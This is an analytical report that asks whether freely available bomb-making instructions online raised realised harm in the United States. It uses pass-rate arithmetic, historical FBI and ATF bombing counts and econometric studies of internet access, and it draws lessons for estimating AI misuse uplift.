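# Dangerous Knowledge on the Internet and the Harm That Followed: The Record and What It Suggests About AI

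## From published instructions to an attack: the question and its terms

Since the 1990s anyone with an internet connection has been able to read instructions for making bombs and firearms, along with much of the open technical literature on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Earlier readers needed a good library, a specialist bookseller or the right acquaintances. Officials expected this wider access to lead to deaths. The US Department of Justice (1997) told Congress that published instructions would continue to play a significant part in terrorism and other violence. The potential readership has since grown to several billion people. Attacks have not increased nearly as much, and for some kinds of weapon it is hard to find any increase.

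The puzzle concerns realised harm, meaning deaths, injuries and damage that occurred, rather than harm that people feared or thought possible. The instructions may have made no difference, but several other explanations could also account for the flat record. Telling them apart takes a little arithmetic and some defined terms.

### How the instructions moved from print to the web

Little of this material began online. In Origins' *It's Not How to Make a Bomb That's the Problem, But Why*, American studies professor Ann Larabee describes how radicals of the 1880s borrowed library chemistry books, rewrote them in kitchen terms and printed them in their newspapers. Irish nationalist groups ran bomb-making schools from New York to St. Louis. The anarchist Johann Most compiled a handbook from Austrian military manuals, and his comrades sold it at picnics. Chicago prosecutors used it as evidence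 after a bomb killed several police officers there in 1886.

*The Anarchist Cookbook*, the most famous book of this kind, came out in 1971. Its author, William Powell, compiled it from police and military publications, and Larabee writes in *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* (Oxford University Press, 2017) that it contained nothing new. Historians of the subject disagree somewhat about how much it taught anyone. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, said in its review of a book-length history of such manuals that the *Cookbook* played an important instructional role in the domestic terrorism of its period. Larabee, however, writes that links between the book and actual crimes have very rarely been proved.

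Small presses later sold similar manuals by mail order and at gun shows. In the 1980s hobbyists typed such texts into computer files and traded them over dial-up bulletin boards, and in the 1990s the files spread to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and then to the web. By 1997 the US Department of Justice had found at least 50 relevant publications in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts on a single website. Alarm had peaked in 1995, when someone posted a recipe within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress eventually made it a crime to distribute such instructions intending them to be used for a federal crime of violence, or to give them to someone known to be planning one.

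### The steps between reading and harm

Several things have to happen before published instructions lead to an injury. Someone has to want to attack, choose a weapon, find instructions for it, get the materials, make the weapon work, avoid detection for long enough, and deliver it to a target.

Each step after the wanting has a pass rate: the share of people attempting the step who complete it. If *N* people a year have the intent, and the six later steps have pass rates *p*₁ to *p*₆, then

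$$\text{expected attacks} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Risk analysts use longer versions of the same formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the success rate of each step, and the damage from a successful attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six parameters for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic, from the number of people with a given background to the deaths that would follow. The extra terms matter when attacks become deadlier without becoming more common, but the short version is enough for counting attacks.

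This example of the chain uses invented numbers. If 8,000 people a year have the intent, then at the pass rates below, 20 of them carry out an attack.

| Step | Pass rate | Attacks a year if everyone passed this step |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a workable weapon | 50% | 40 |
| Finding instructions | 80% | 25 |
| Getting the materials | 50% | 40 |
| Making the weapon work | 5% | 400 |
| Avoiding detection | 50% | 40 |
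| Delivering it | 50% | 40 |

The right-hand column follows from the rule that removing a barrier with pass rate *q* multiplies successful attacks by at most 1/*q*. If a new source of help raises that pass rate from *q* to 1 and changes nothing else, dividing the new number of attacks by the old one cancels every other term and leaves 1/*q*. This is the maximum because no pass rate can exceed 1.

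So if 80% of would-be attackers already find the instructions they need, giving everyone perfect instructions for free can increase attacks by at most a quarter (1/0.8 = 1.25). Perfect help with a step that only 5% complete could multiply attacks by twenty. The step with the lowest pass rate is the bottleneck, and even slight help there can match perfect help elsewhere. In this example, raising the 5% to 10% adds 20 attacks a year, as many as completely removing one of the 50% barriers, while removing the instructions barrier adds only 5.

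Murray and colleagues apply something close to this when they estimate how much AI raises the success rate of each step in a cyberattack. They skip any step whose success rate already exceeds 85%, because there is little left to gain. A rise from 85% to 100% is a relative increase of about 18%.

Help with several steps can raise the total more than help with one, because the factors multiply. Removing both the 80% and the 5% barriers would take the invented total from 20 to 500, a factor of 25. So it matters a great deal whether a source supplies only a recipe or also helps readers get materials and fix mistakes.

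### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

All this assumes that the steps are independent: a person's chance of passing one step does not depend on whether they passed the last, and changing one pass rate leaves the others the same. In practice, the steps are not independent. Someone who cannot find a recipe is probably also worse than average at following one. If the 20% who fail to find instructions would pass the remaining steps at half the rate of everyone else, giving them the instructions increases the number of attacks by an eighth, half the increase the rule allows.

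Righetti splits the population by education. He estimates that about one in five people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory without AI help, compared with one in a hundred science and engineering graduates and one in a thousand others. A single average would hide these differences and mislead anyone estimating the effect of a new tool that brings in people from the last group.

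Dependence between steps can also work in the other direction and raise the benefit of help above the 1/*q* ceiling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes preparatory steps in a cyberattack, such as reconnaissance, that arguably cannot fail. If so, their pass rate is 100%, and by the rule better help with them has no benefit. But good reconnaissance makes the later steps easier. According to the same paper, help with planning may also change how many people are capable of attacking, or how often they try. A clear recipe might do this too, by tempting someone who would otherwise only have daydreamed about an attack. The 1/*q* ceiling holds only if *N* stays fixed and the other pass rates do not rise.

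Persistence also lowers the barrier. A person with a 5% chance of success per try, who can try twenty times without getting hurt or caught, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing the barrier therefore adds less to that person's chance of success than it would for someone who could try only once.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is also an unreliable way to estimate how likely an attack is in absolute terms. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist John Mueller lists twenty obstacles facing a terrorist group that wants to build an atomic bomb. If the group has a 50% chance of clearing each one, its odds of clearing them all are less than one in a million. At one in three, they fall to less than one in three billion. The conclusion that such a plot is very hard seems reasonable, but the result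 is highly sensitive to the chance assumed for each obstacle: at 80%, the odds are about one in 87. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They think such models are useful for locating disagreements but misleading as a way to put a number on the risk.

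The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". People forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that every earlier stage succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same end, and they tend to pick middling numbers, so that listing enough stages makes anything look impossible. In his example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination in August 2015, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at a total of about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while traders on prediction markets put it at 74%.

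Even careful specialists have this problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of how often an attacker with AI help would complete a full network intrusion. Multiplying the success rates of the phases gave 0.084, while estimating the rate directly from test evidence gave 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper does not resolve the difference.

The 1/*q* rule avoids the worst of this because it uses ratios. Under Mueller's 50% assumption, a perfect stolen blueprint that removed one obstacle would double the group's chances, whether the other nineteen obstacles were easy or close to impossible. The rule requires only *q*, measured among people who intend harm and for the period before the new source appeared.

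The effect of putting bomb recipes on the internet therefore depends heavily on how easily a would-be bomber could find instructions in, say, 1990. Larabee argues in Origins that nobody has adequately shown the web to be more dangerous than the library, and that the Oklahoma City bomber could have carried out his attack with nineteenth-century knowledge. If she is right, *q* was already high and the arithmetic gives only a modest rise. However, her historical cases are mostly organised movements with their own teachers and newspapers. A solitary sixteen-year-old in a small town had neither, so *q* may have been much lower for that person.

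### Two kinds of knowledge, and the right comparison

Finding a recipe and making it work are separate steps partly because they draw on different knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down, as in a design, recipe or protocol. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or by working beside others, and written instructions leave it out. A bread recipe can give the oven temperature but not the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. The political scientist Michael Kenney built his study of militants' practical skill around this distinction. If the main obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, posting another thousand recipes raises the already high share of people who find one, but not the low share who then make it work.

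How much tacit knowledge matters is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely on it too heavily and so create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They also point to past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses, which, if they succeed, make some tacit knowledge explicit. These are fair points against treating the need for tacit knowledge as an absolute barrier. But a single success is also compatible with a low success rate, such as one person in twenty.

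To judge the effect of a source of information, one has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the source. Suppose police find a downloaded recipe in a bomber's flat. Without the download, he might have gone to a library and built the same bomb. He might have used a knife or a car instead, in which case the bomb was a substitution, meaning a new method used by someone who would otherwise have caused similar harm by another. Or he might have given up. Finding the recipe doesn't show which of these he would have done, and the whole of the harm traces back to it only if he would have given up. Larabee makes a related objection in her Oxford University Press essay, that discussions of the *Cookbook* tie it to mass murders simply because the killers owned a copy.

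Substitution can cancel out a real effect. Downes and Hobbs cite research on airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings but had roughly no overall effect once researchers counted the attacks that took their place. Similarly, easier bomb-making might raise the number of bombings while total deaths barely change, because the new bombers would otherwise have used guns.

Marginal uplift is how much one source of help increases a person's ability to cause harm, measured against a baseline of what that person could do with the other sources available. The baseline changes over time. It consisted of libraries, mail-order presses and acquaintances for the early web, and for an AI model it also includes the web.

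### What a proportionate rise would look like

The number of attacks depends on how many people have intent and what share of them find instructions, and the total number of readers is not a step in the chain. That share cannot exceed 100%, and nearly all new readers have no wish to hurt anybody. Larabee judges, without giving a count, that only a handful of the manuals' millions of readers ever try the instructions, and almost never effectively. So if the number of people able to read bomb recipes grows a thousandfold, attacks may rise by a quarter or less. A proportionate rise, in any sense worth testing, is the rise predicted by the change in pass rates among people with intent, plus the effect of any intent the material itself created.

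A flat count of attacks supports "no increase seen" but does not establish "no effect", which is a claim about how many attacks there would have been without the internet. In the invented example of 20 attacks a year, suppose the internet removes the instructions barrier, which multiplies attacks by 1.25, while tighter controls on materials cut that step's pass rate from 50% to 40% over the same period. The total is still 20, but without the internet it would have been 16, so the internet causes four attacks a year even though the count stays flat. A rise would be just as ambiguous, since the number of people with intent can grow for reasons unrelated to published instructions.

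Chance can also hide a small effect. If attacks occur independently and the true average is 20 a year, counts of 16 or 24 are common. If the average rose to 25, researchers would need about seven years of data on each side of the rise for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a change from noise. Few causes of political violence stay constant for fourteen years. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, events outside their control that expose some people or places and not others, and compare the two groups. If broadband reached one district years before its neighbour because of geography, they can use the neighbour to estimate the counterfactual.

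A flat record is still good at ruling out large effects on common kinds of attack, though it is poor at ruling out small ones. A twentyfold rise, from 20 attacks to 400, would be obvious within a year. Murray and colleagues say of their own models that if one predicts ten times the damage and consistently measured yearly figures show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model.

The record is weakest on tail risk, the risk from very rare and very destructive events, which Murray and colleagues would model separately. No such event has occurred in thirty years, but if the underlying rate has been constant, that rules out only rates above about one a decade at 95% confidence.

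## Bomb recipes online and bombings in the United States

The United States is a good place to look for the predicted rise because the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) have counted bombings there since the 1970s. American officials also put their prediction in writing in April 1997, when most of the country was still offline, so readers can check it against what happened next.

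### The 1997 report and the law that followed

The Oklahoma City bombing of 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people, prompted the prediction. Less than a month later Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that anyone could find bomb-making guides on the internet, in bookshops and in public libraries. He also warned that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limited what Congress could do. In June Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach bomb-making, or distribute information about it, while intending or knowing that someone would probably use it to commit an offence. The Senate approved her amendment unanimously, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it in the final antiterrorism bill with an order for the Attorney General to study the subject. Senator Joe Biden tried to restore the amendment and lost by 51 votes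 to 48.

For the study, the Department of Justice formed a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and ATF. Some members searched for bomb-making instructions to see how hard they were to find, while investigators reviewed case files for signs that bombers had used such instructions.

Bomb-making instructions were very easy to find. Besides the 50 or more books in the Library of Congress and the 110 texts on one website, the committee noted 48 underground manuals in the FBI's explosives library, all easy to buy. Handbooks for soldiers, road builders and farmers contained equally useful information. A bombing suspect in a Kansas case admitted basing his device on a general-interest magazine's account of a murder investigation.

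There was much less evidence that bombers were using the internet. ATF reported at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature that suspects had obtained online. ATF's yearly counts, published in the federal Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics table *Explosives incidents reported to or investigated by the Bureau*, add up to almost 23,000 actual and attempted bombings from 1985 to 1995. The 34 cases equal about one in 670 of those. The web did not exist for most of that period, so this ratio is a little unfair as a test of the prediction. But even if all 34 cases dated from 1994 or later, they would equal only 0.6% of the bombings in 1994 and 1995. The true share was surely higher, because police can search only the homes of suspects they identify, but nobody knows by how much.

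Nearly all the crimes that the Department described individually, including some plots to use the poison ricin, involved books, pamphlets or mail-order manuals. In many of these cases, it had only circumstantial evidence that the owner had followed the text. Its clearest internet case was an accident in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, in August 1996. Two boys, aged 11 and 14, suffered bad burns when a mixture they had read about online caught fire on a kitchen stove. The same month, a Usenet user complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off.

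An FBI survey had found that bombings almost quadrupled between 1984 and 1994, but the Department conceded that it had "no empirical data" on what percentage of the rise, if any, came from the wider availability of instructions. The FBI and ATF relied on individual cases when they forecast that instructions would continue to play a significant role. That forecast is also hard to reconcile with the Department's other main finding. If anyone could already get detailed instructions from a library or a catalogue, then the share of would-be bombers who found them was high before the web arrived, and by the 1/*q* rule the web could add little.

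Feinstein's proposal took two more years to become law. Conference committees removed it from two defence bills. According to the Congressional Research Service, it passed in 1999 as part of a private bill for the relief of one company, Kerr-McGee, with little comment in either chamber. The provision, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), applies only to people who intend to help with a violent crime or know that they are doing so, and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

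Congress could hardly have gone further, because the Department had advised that the courts would almost certainly not let the government suppress facts already in encyclopaedias and official manuals. Publishers who set out to help criminals have less protection. Later in 1997, a federal appeals court refused First Amendment protection to a manual on contract killing that a reader had followed in murdering three people. Its publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. The 1999 law left ordinary publication alone, so the recipes stayed online and researchers could not study the effect of removing them.

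### What the agencies counted

In the table below, figures up to 1999 come from the FBI except where marked, and later figures come from ATF. The middle column covers explosive and incendiary devices, whether or not they worked. The right-hand column covers only explosive devices that went off. A dash means the published summary gives no comparable figure.

| Year | Actual and attempted bombings | Explosive bombings that went off |
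|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2,074 | 1,088 |
| 1983 | 687 | 442 |
| 1984 | 803 | 518 |
| 1989 | 1,208 (ATF: 1,699) | 641 (ATF: 1,065) |
| 1991 | 2,499 (ATF: 2,490) | 1,551 (ATF: 1,585) |
| 1992 | 2,989 | 1,911 |
| 1994 | 3,163 | 1,916 |
| 1995 | 2,577 | 1,562 |
| 1998 | 2,300 | – |
| 1999 | 1,797 | – |
| 2004 | 1,028 | 655 |
| 2005 | 709 | 465 |
| 2006 | 706 | 476 |
| 2016 | – | 439 |
| 2019 | – | 251 |
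| 2024 | – | 353 |
| 2025 | – | 254 |

The near-quadrupling that alarmed Congress depends heavily on its starting year. The FBI figures in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Bombing incidents known to police* go back to 1973. They fall by two-thirds between 1975 and 1983, when *The Anarchist Cookbook* was already in print. The survey started from 1984, near the low point. Measured from 1975, the rise to 1994 is about 50%.

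The size of the increase also depends on which agency was counting. From 1984 to 1994, bombings rose by a factor of 3.9 in the FBI's figures and 3.2 in ATF's. For 1989, the FBI recorded 1,208 bombings and ATF recorded 1,699 in the same four categories. From 1992 to 1995 their figures are identical, presumably because the two agencies were by then pooling their reports. As the gap closed between 1989 and 1991, the FBI's count doubled while ATF's rose by 47%. The FBI's count therefore probably rose partly because the FBI learned of bombings that ATF already knew about.

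The FBI also changed its counting methods in those years. Its Bomb Data Center took over the counting in 1988, and in 1990 it began including hoaxes, accidental explosions and recovered devices in its tables. The second change probably added little to the totals used here, since the FBI's *1993 Bomb Summary* lists that year's 404 hoaxes separately from the 2,980 bombings.

Some of the rise was real, because ATF's own count tripled, but the rise came too early for the web to be the main cause. More than nine-tenths of the 1984–94 increase had happened by 1992 on either agency's figures, when hardly anyone outside universities, laboratories and a few companies used the internet. Hobbyists were already trading recipes over dial-up bulletin boards and may have contributed something. Print is another possible cause. *America's Bomb Culture*, written for Time during the peak, called the spread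 of bomb-making know-how a significant factor and pointed mainly to mail-order publishers.

Bombings then fell as tens of millions of Americans went online. The FBI's *1998 Bombing Incidents* (1999) gives a total of 2,300, up 4% from the previous year but below the 1995 total. The FBI's *1999 Bombing Incidents* (2003) gives 1,797, down 30% from 1995. Officials and experts were slow to recognize the decline. A National Academies report warned that information on the internet was "compounding the bombing threat", although a table in the same passage showed that the total had just dropped from 3,163 to 2,577.

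Later counts are lower still. The United States Bomb Data Center, now part of ATF, recorded 1,028 actual and attempted bombings in 2004 and around 700 in each of the next two years. ATF's narrower count of explosive bombings was 655 in 2004. It fell to 439 in 2016, according to ATF's *2017 Explosives Incident Report*, and to 251 in 2019, according to the *2019 Explosives Incident Report*. The *2024 Explosives Incident Report* shows a rise to 353.

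The ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report*, the newest edition, counts 254 bombings. ATF describes this as a 15% fall from the previous year, but the fall from its published figure of 353 is 28%. ATF may have mistakenly used the figure for all explosions, including accidents, which did fall by 15%. It also cautions that fewer open-source reports and changed procedures may have lowered its totals. This count excludes firebombs, but the ATF's *2025 Arson Incident Report* lists 209 fires that involved an incendiary device. Adding them gives 463, compared with 828 explosive and incendiary bombings in 2004.

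### Mailboxes and murders

Few of these bombings resembled the one in Oklahoma City. According to ATF figures cited in Time, about half of the bombing attempts in 1993 were vandalism, 13% were revenge and fewer than 1% were protest. In 1995, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, 932 of the 2,577 bombings hit mailboxes or other minor private property, and the damage averaged $84. Chris Ronay, a former chief of the FBI's Explosives Unit, told The Forensic Panel that "kids are experimenting and that's where the numbers come from." Terrorism fell as bombings rose. The FBI recorded 51 terrorist incidents of all kinds in 1982 and none in 1994, the peak year for bombings, according to the Sourcebook's *Terrorist incidents and preventions*.

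Bombings by teenage vandals are a fairly sensitive test of the prediction that free recipes would increase bombings. These teenagers had little access to organised teachers, many of them went online early, and blowing up a mailbox takes little skill or planning. But a count made up mostly of mailbox bombings would barely change if other kinds of bombing increased. If the number of people using bombs to commit murder had doubled from 30 a year to 60, a total of 2,500 would have risen by about 1%.

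Casualty figures show the serious cases better. *The United States twenty-year experience with bombing incidents* (Journal of Trauma, 2005) analysed 36,110 incidents from 1983 to 2002, which injured 5,931 people and killed 699. Attempted bombings made up 21% of the incidents, and in another 3% the device went off prematurely. In explosive bombings with a known motive, homicide accounted for about three-quarters of both the injuries and the deaths. Private homes were the scene of 29% of incidents and more than half the deaths.

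Only 4% of incidents happened at government buildings, but these caused a quarter of the deaths, almost all of them in the Oklahoma City bombing. That attack and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York together account for about a quarter of everyone killed or injured by bombs in those twenty years. The yearly number of bombings is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do, and two or three attackers can change the casualty figures for a whole decade.

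Even so, deaths rose and fell roughly as incidents did. The FBI counted an average of 15 deaths a year from 1983 to 1985, 35 from 1992 to 1994, and 14 from 1997 to 1999. In ATF's figures for 2004 to 2006, the average was about 10. Over those three years, devices that exploded before anyone had placed them killed 17 people, while explosive and incendiary bombings that went off as planned killed 12. ATF does not record whether the makers had followed written instructions, but its figures suggest that making and handling a bomb remained a serious barrier well after recipes became free.

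### Other reasons for the fall

Other things changed while bombings fell. Statisticians call this confounding: when several possible causes move together, a single national total cannot separate them.

Some of the fall may come from a change in how bombings were counted. In August 2004 the Attorney General moved the counting to ATF, according to Police Chief's *U.S. Bomb Data Center*. That autumn the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Arson and Explosives Intelligence Databases* (2004) described the FBI and ATF systems as duplicative, which means that local police had been reporting to two places. Ending reports to one of them could lower the count even if the number of bombings stayed the same. The categories also changed slightly, because the FBI counted premature explosions as bombings and ATF by 2004 listed them separately, though there were only 41 that year.

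Which agencies report affects the counts more than how incidents are defined. Federal agencies have had to report incidents to ATF since 1996, but state and local agencies do so voluntarily, according to the United States Bomb Data Center. Uneven reporting can greatly distort the totals. For example, ATF's records for 2025 contain 2,257 fires in Illinois and 1,749 in Texas, which has more than twice as many people. Since 2021 ATF has also added incidents gathered from news reports, which raises its explosives counts. A percentage change calculated across any of these breaks in the data is only a rough guide.

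The figures showing a fall between 1995 and 1999 are more reliable, since the same FBI unit did the counting throughout. But most of the fall came between 1998 and 1999, when bombings dropped by 22% and hoax devices by 61%. Bombers and hoaxers may both have lost interest, or some police forces may have stopped sending in their forms.

Tighter control of explosives explains little of the fall. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the Safe Explosives Act of 2002 introduced background checks for licence holders and for employees who handle explosives, along with regular inspections of licence holders' premises. The Act came too late to affect bombings in the 1990s, and it covered products that few bombers used. In the National Academies' figures for 1994, dynamite, blasting agents and a few other fillers together made up 2% of the materials in destructive devices.

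Better bomb disposal cannot explain it either. The FBI's school had trained 4,770 bomb technicians by the end of 1993, but when a technician disarms a device, the incident is counted as "attempted" instead of "actual" and the total stays the same. Arrests could lower the total, since catching one group of teenagers might prevent a dozen bombings.

The general fall in crime is the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. Murder, burglary and car theft, none of which depends on published instructions, all declined in the United States during the later 1990s. Whatever made young men less likely to steal cars probably also made them less likely to blow up mailboxes. In the earlier arithmetic, *N*, the number of people with intent, was shrinking while the internet may have been raising one of the pass rates.

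### How large an effect the fall could hide

We can calculate how far *N* and the other pass rates would have had to fall to hide an effect of a given size. Suppose the internet multiplied bombings by some factor between 1995 and 1999. Dividing the 1999 total by that factor gives the number of bombings that would have occurred without the internet. Comparing that number with the 2,577 bombings in 1995 gives the fall that other causes must have produced.

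| Effect of the internet on bombings | Bombings in 1999 without it | Fall due to other causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,797 | 30% |
| Raised by a quarter | about 1,440 | 44% |
| Doubled | about 900 | 65% |
| Multiplied by five | about 360 | 86% |
| Multiplied by ten | about 180 | 93% |

The older FBI figures give some idea of which of these falls are believable. Between 1973 and 1995, the largest drop over any four years was 44%, from 1,220 bombings in 1979 to 687 in 1983. A fall that steep would have been just enough to hide a 25% increase caused by the internet, so an effect of that size could have occurred. Hiding a doubling would have taken a fall one and a half times as large as that, at a time when other crimes were declining but not collapsing. A tenfold effect is not credible, because it would mean that bombing would have all but disappeared from the United States without the internet.

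The calculation covers only the change after 1995. If the people most eager to read bomb recipes were already online by then, the starting figure includes part of the internet's effect. The steep rise before 1992 and the 34 recovered texts both suggest that this part was small, but neither proves it.

If online instructions made bombers more competent, the share of devices that worked should have risen, however many people were trying. In the FBI's figures, it fell from 76% in 1995 to 70% in 1999. But for 1989, the share is roughly 70% in the FBI's figures and 81% in ATF's, a gap nearly twice as large as that drop. Better bomb disposal also lowers the share. The drop is therefore weak evidence against a large gain in competence, and no evidence about a small one.

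An effect too small to see in the totals could still have hurt people. If the internet raised bombings by a quarter, it caused about 360 of the bombings in 1999. If these were typical of that year's bombings, they killed about two people and injured 23. At that rate, it would take about ninety years to equal the deaths at Oklahoma City. Yearly totals made up mostly of damaged mailboxes cannot show whether online instructions ever make an attack on that scale possible. An increase of a quarter is easier to look for, but that requires comparing places that went online at different times.

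## Statistical studies of internet access and violence

Several groups of economists have compared places with more and less internet access, and most found that some kind of violence rose with access. The crimes that rose were mainly assaults, vandalism, arson and sexual offences, which people can commit without reading any instructions.

A count of attacks combines two different effects of the internet. Propaganda, recruitment and contact with like-minded people can give more people a motive, which increases *N*, the number of people with intent. The internet can also spread know-how, which increases the share of those people who find workable instructions and turn them into a weapon. The 1997 prediction about bomb recipes was about know-how.

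### Attacks across borders

After 2001, many officials and scholars feared that the internet would help groups such as al Qaeda strike Western countries. In *Why the Internet Is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014), the political scientist David Benson found that internet access had spread around the world without a matching rise in completed terrorist attacks across international borders.

*The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey, 2014), an article in Reason magazine, gave a sympathetic account of Benson's evidence. Benson listed al Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011 and measured the group's capability by how many people it killed and wounded. Casualties fell steeply after the American embassy bombings of 1998 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Benson attributed most of the fall to the loss of safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, where members could meet and train in person. He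 argued that bomb schematics were no substitute for experience of making weapons. After 2005, local organisations carried out almost all of al Qaeda's successful attacks, some of them in countries such as Mali and Niger, where fewer than 3% of people were online.

Benson's explanation is that governments use the internet too. Extremists who recruit or plan online leave traces, and investigators have become good at following them. He concludes that security services gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do, so at worst it gives terrorists no net advantage. He also thinks analysts overrate the internet because they start from an attack and then look for what the attacker did online. Nearly everyone uses the internet, so they nearly always find something, just as they would once have found letters and telephone calls.

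The objection to working backwards is good, but Benson's own evidence doesn't show how many attacks there would have been without the internet. Al Qaeda lost its havens and became the target of a worldwide manhunt while the internet was spreading. If the manhunt halved the number of completed attacks and the internet doubled it, the count would stay flat. Counting only completed attacks also hides any rise in attempts that the police stopped.

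The fact that terrorism is concentrated in places with little internet access also doesn't prove much. Bailey notes that five countries (Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Nigeria and Syria), where internet use ranged from 6% to 38%, accounted for 82% of deaths from terrorism in 2013. Most of these countries were fighting civil wars or insurgencies, which lead to terrorist attacks and keep people offline.

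One figure in Bailey's article points the other way. According to the economist Todd Sandler, transnational attacks fell sharply during the 1990s, but the share that caused casualties rose from about 20% in the mid-1990s to about 50%. Attackers may have become more competent, or they may have come to care more about killing people and less about publicity.

### Why a straight line misses the pattern

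Mahmood and Jetter (2018), in *Communications Technology and Terrorism*, began with the same two forces as Benson, help for terrorists and help for the police, but expected the balance between them to shift as technology spread. In their model a person spends a fraction *β* of their time on terrorism and the rest on a job that pays *w*. Communications technology, *τ*, runs from 0 (nobody can communicate at all) to 1. The person's payoff is

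$$\pi(\beta) = (1-\tau)(\beta\tau)^{\alpha} + (1-\beta)w$$

The term (1 − *τ*) is the chance of not getting caught, which falls steadily as technology improves. The next term is what the terrorist gains from publicity and easier coordination. Because *α* lies between 0 and 1, each improvement in technology adds less to that gain than the one before. The time that maximises the payoff is

$$\beta^{*} = \left[\frac{\alpha\,\tau^{\alpha}(1-\tau)}{w}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

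This is zero at both ends of the scale and highest at *τ* = *α*/(1 + *α*). The first newspapers and television sets bring an attacker a large new audience at little extra risk. Later improvements add few new viewers, while the risk of capture keeps growing.

To test this, they took the number of attacks per country and year from the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, for up to 199 countries between 1970 and 2014. They measured technology with an index that combines internet users, households with a television, and trade in newspapers. With controls for income, population, democracy, armed conflict and the lasting differences between countries, the fitted curve for an index value *x* is

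$$\ln(\text{expected attacks}) = 4.35x - 4.07x^{2} + \text{other terms}$$

It peaks at about 0.53, close to the scores of India, Nigeria and Yemen in the early 2010s. The same rise of 0.10 in the index has very different effects along the curve:

| Change in the index | Predicted change in attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.32 to 0.42 (Sierra Leone to Papua New Guinea) | +14% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 (Bhutan to Sri Lanka) | +3% |
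| 0.55 to 0.65 (Sri Lanka to the Dominican Republic) | −5% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 (Brazil to Sweden) | −16% |

On the fitted curve, a country that climbed from 0.2 to the peak would have 58% more attacks than it started with, but by 0.9 it would have about 9% fewer than at the start. A straight line fitted across this range is almost flat because the rise and the fall cancel. When Mahmood and Jetter fitted a straight line without controls, they got a slope of 0.329 with a standard error of 1.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the squared term revealed the hump. A researcher who looked only for a steady rise would have reported no relationship. A flat worldwide total could likewise combine increases in some countries with decreases in others.

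The hump is limited evidence about the internet, because hardly anyone was online for the first half of the period and the index moved mostly with television and newspapers. The index is also strongly correlated with income per person (0.76). Mahmood and Jetter control for income and find the same shape within groups of richer and poorer countries, but they have no natural experiment to rule out the effects of other things that change as a country develops.

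Under-reporting could also create the rising half of the curve, since the database relies on published reports and may miss attacks in places with few media outlets. The hump remains in countries with a free or partly free press, and when only attacks that killed someone are counted. The placebo tests are less reassuring. Civil conflict showed no hump, as expected, but it did become significantly rarer at high values of the index. Part of the fall in terrorism may therefore come from whatever makes highly connected countries more peaceful in general.

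The model includes publicity, recruitment, coordination and policing, but not bomb recipes. A smaller share of attacks succeeded in countries with more communications technology, which is the only result that bears on attackers' competence. Better instructions should have raised that share, though better policing could have outweighed their effect.

### Broadband and racial hate crime in the United States

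Broadband companies build first where they expect customers, so counties that got broadband early differ from other counties in many ways. To account for this, Chan, Ghose and Seamans (2016), in *The Internet and Racial Hate Crimes*, used the slope of the land as what economists call an instrument. Steep ground makes cables expensive to lay but has no obvious direct effect on racial hatred. They predicted from slope how fast broadband providers would arrive in each county, then checked whether hate crime rose faster where providers were predicted to arrive faster.

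Chan and colleagues combined the FBI's hate-crime reports with federal counts of broadband providers for 2001 to 2008. They estimate that one more provider in a county raised racial hate crimes by about 21%. The average county had 1.56 providers, so adding one is a big change in access. They convert the increase to 865 extra crimes a year, but 21% of the 1,761 crimes a year in their sample is about 377.

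People acting alone committed the extra crimes. Crimes by several offenders together did not rise significantly. Broadband did not lead to more local hate groups, and it had no significant effect in counties that already had them. The increase occurred only in places with above-average segregation or above-average use of racist search terms.

Several checks support a causal link between broadband and hate crime. Broadband had no detectable effect on murder, robbery or burglary. The spread of broadband in later years did not predict hate crime in the 1990s, before broadband arrived. A separate survey of victims showed no sign that broadband made people more likely to report crimes.

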